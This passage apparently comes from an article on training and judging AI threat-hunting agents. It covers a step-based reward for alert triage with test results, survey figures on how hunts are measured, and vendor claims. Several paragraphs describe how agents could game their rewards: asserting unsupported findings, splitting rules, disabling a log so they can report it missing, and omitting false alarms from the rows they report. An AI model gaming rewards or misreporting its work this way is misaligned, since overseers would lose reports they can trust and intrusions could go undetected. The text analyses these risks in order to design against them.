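The reward comes from a checklist written for each step of past investigations. Three leading models propose what to do next, another model extracts the findings that those proposals look for, and a panel of three models ranks the findings by importance. During training, the small model suggests eight next steps, and a separate model checks which findings each one targets. With four findings on the list, the weights are 16, 9, 4 and 1, from most to least important. A step that targets the first and third findings earns (16 + 4) / 30 = 0.67, while one that targets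 the second, third and fourth earns (9 + 4 + 1) / 30 = 0.47. Asking any question adds 0.2, and correct formatting adds 0.05.

Nobody runs the suggested questions during training, and the final verdict doesn't affect the reward. This suits hunts that find nothing because a good question gets the same reward whether or not an attack caused the alert. Of the 770 alerts used for training and validation, 618 were harmless.

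They then tested the model on 1,400 alerts from a different network, 400 of which were attacks.

| Training reward | F1 | Steps per alert |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| Questions and formatting only | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| Checklist and formatting, no credit for questions | 0.77 | 3.1 |
| Full reward, with the checklist ranking reversed | 0.75 | not reported |
| Full reward | 0.87 | 3.7 |

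The second row shows the risk of rewarding effort. Those models investigated longest but did worse than calling every alert an attack, which would score 0.44. Even with the ranking reversed, the model did far better than before training. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a list of relevant findings, regardless of their order.

The small model trained with the full reward caught 86% of attacks with a false positive rate of 4.9%. GPT-5-mini caught 76% with a false positive rate of 16.4%. If 1% of alerts were attacks, about 15% of the first model's alarms would be real. At the Illinois center's rate of one attack in 10,000 alerts, only about one alarm in 570 would be real.

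*I2C-GRPO* acknowledges a weakness in its reward. The reward credits a finding that the model asserts before the evidence supports it, and it doesn't penalize assertions that are unsupported, repeated or absent from the checklist. A model could raise its reward by naming everything it might find. The researchers didn't track whether their model did this, or test whether higher-scoring questions retrieved more evidence. The test attack was also a flood of traffic, which is much easier to notice than Calder's intruder. The experiment shows that rewarding the steps can improve triage without a reward for the verdict, but it doesn't test open hunting, because every investigation started from an alert.

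### By-products and how practitioners measure hunts

An empty hunt can still produce a useful detection rule. The search Calder's analyst ran would work as a rule that raises an alert whenever a program's account logs in from a new machine. With 14 such logins in 90 days, the rule would fire about once a week, and it would have fired on day 10. It would be worth having even if all 14 logins had been harmless. Hunts also turn up missing logs that every later hunt would need. If Calder fixed its logging so that nine in ten intruders left usable traces, rather than three in four, an empty hunt would lower the chance of an intruder to 0.6% instead of 0.8%.

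PEAK, a hunting framework that Splunk published in 2023, recommends measuring hunts by results such as the rules created, incidents opened and logging gaps found. Many hunting teams don't formally measure their results. The share that does rose from 34% in 2023 to 64% in 2024, according to the SANS Institute, then fell to 51% in its *SANS 2025 Threat Hunting Survey* (2025). Help Net Security's *Half of threat hunters say bad data is their biggest problem* (2026) reports that it was 40% in the 2026 survey. Only 37% of programs follow a formally defined method.

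The share of respondents who said hunting had improved their security by at least 50% over the past year also fell, from 47% in 2022 to 11% in 2026. These are the respondents' own estimates, so hunting may be helping less, or teams may be judging themselves more strictly. Lemon thinks teams that stopped measuring have stopped noticing results.

Rewarding by-products can lead an agent to neglect the hunt itself. If each new rule earned 0.1, one rule would be worth more than eight honest hunts at 0.012 each. An agent could split one useful rule into ten narrow ones, report the same logging gap every month or, if it could change settings, switch off a log and then report it missing. Calder could give the agent read-only access, reward each gap only once, after somebody confirms it, and reward a rule only if it catches a staged attack that existing rules miss and it rarely fires on past logs.

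*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a follow-up to *CTI-REALM*, explains that half the total reward depends on how well the rows the agent reports from its query match the answer key. An agent could raise this score by leaving out false alarms that its query returned. Rerunning the query and scoring its actual output would prevent this.

Companies that sell hunting agents already advertise the by-products of hunts. Dropzone AI claims its agent delivers "measurable security improvements even when no active threats are found," because each hunt also reports visibility gaps, misconfigurations and opportunities for new rules, according to Help Net Security's *Dropzone AI releases autonomous Threat Hunting agent for continuous SOC detection*. The company says the agent logs every query and filtering step, and that one hunt reduced 464,000 events to nine fully investigated findings.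 In SC Media, Jack Naglieri likewise argues that hunting agents leave an audit trail showing that a company is investigating and not just storing logs. Such a trail can show that an agent searched, but even if the trail is complete, the search may have been poor.

Help Net Security's *Dropzone AI turns threat hunting into a routine SOC operation*, which covers the announcement of the product's general availability, adds that the agent remembers activity known to be harmless and filters it out. Like the filters on decoy alerts, this could hide an intruder who uses a familiar account. Dropzone AI also says the agent automated the equivalent of 200 years of hunting work during its trial period. That figure measures effort and depends on how long a person would have taken. The earlier announcement put a manual hunt at up to 40 hours, and the later one at 10 to 20.

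Neither announcement gives the share of intruders that the agent finds, so a customer can't calculate how much less likely an empty report makes an intrusion. They could estimate that share by planting attacks before relying on the reports.
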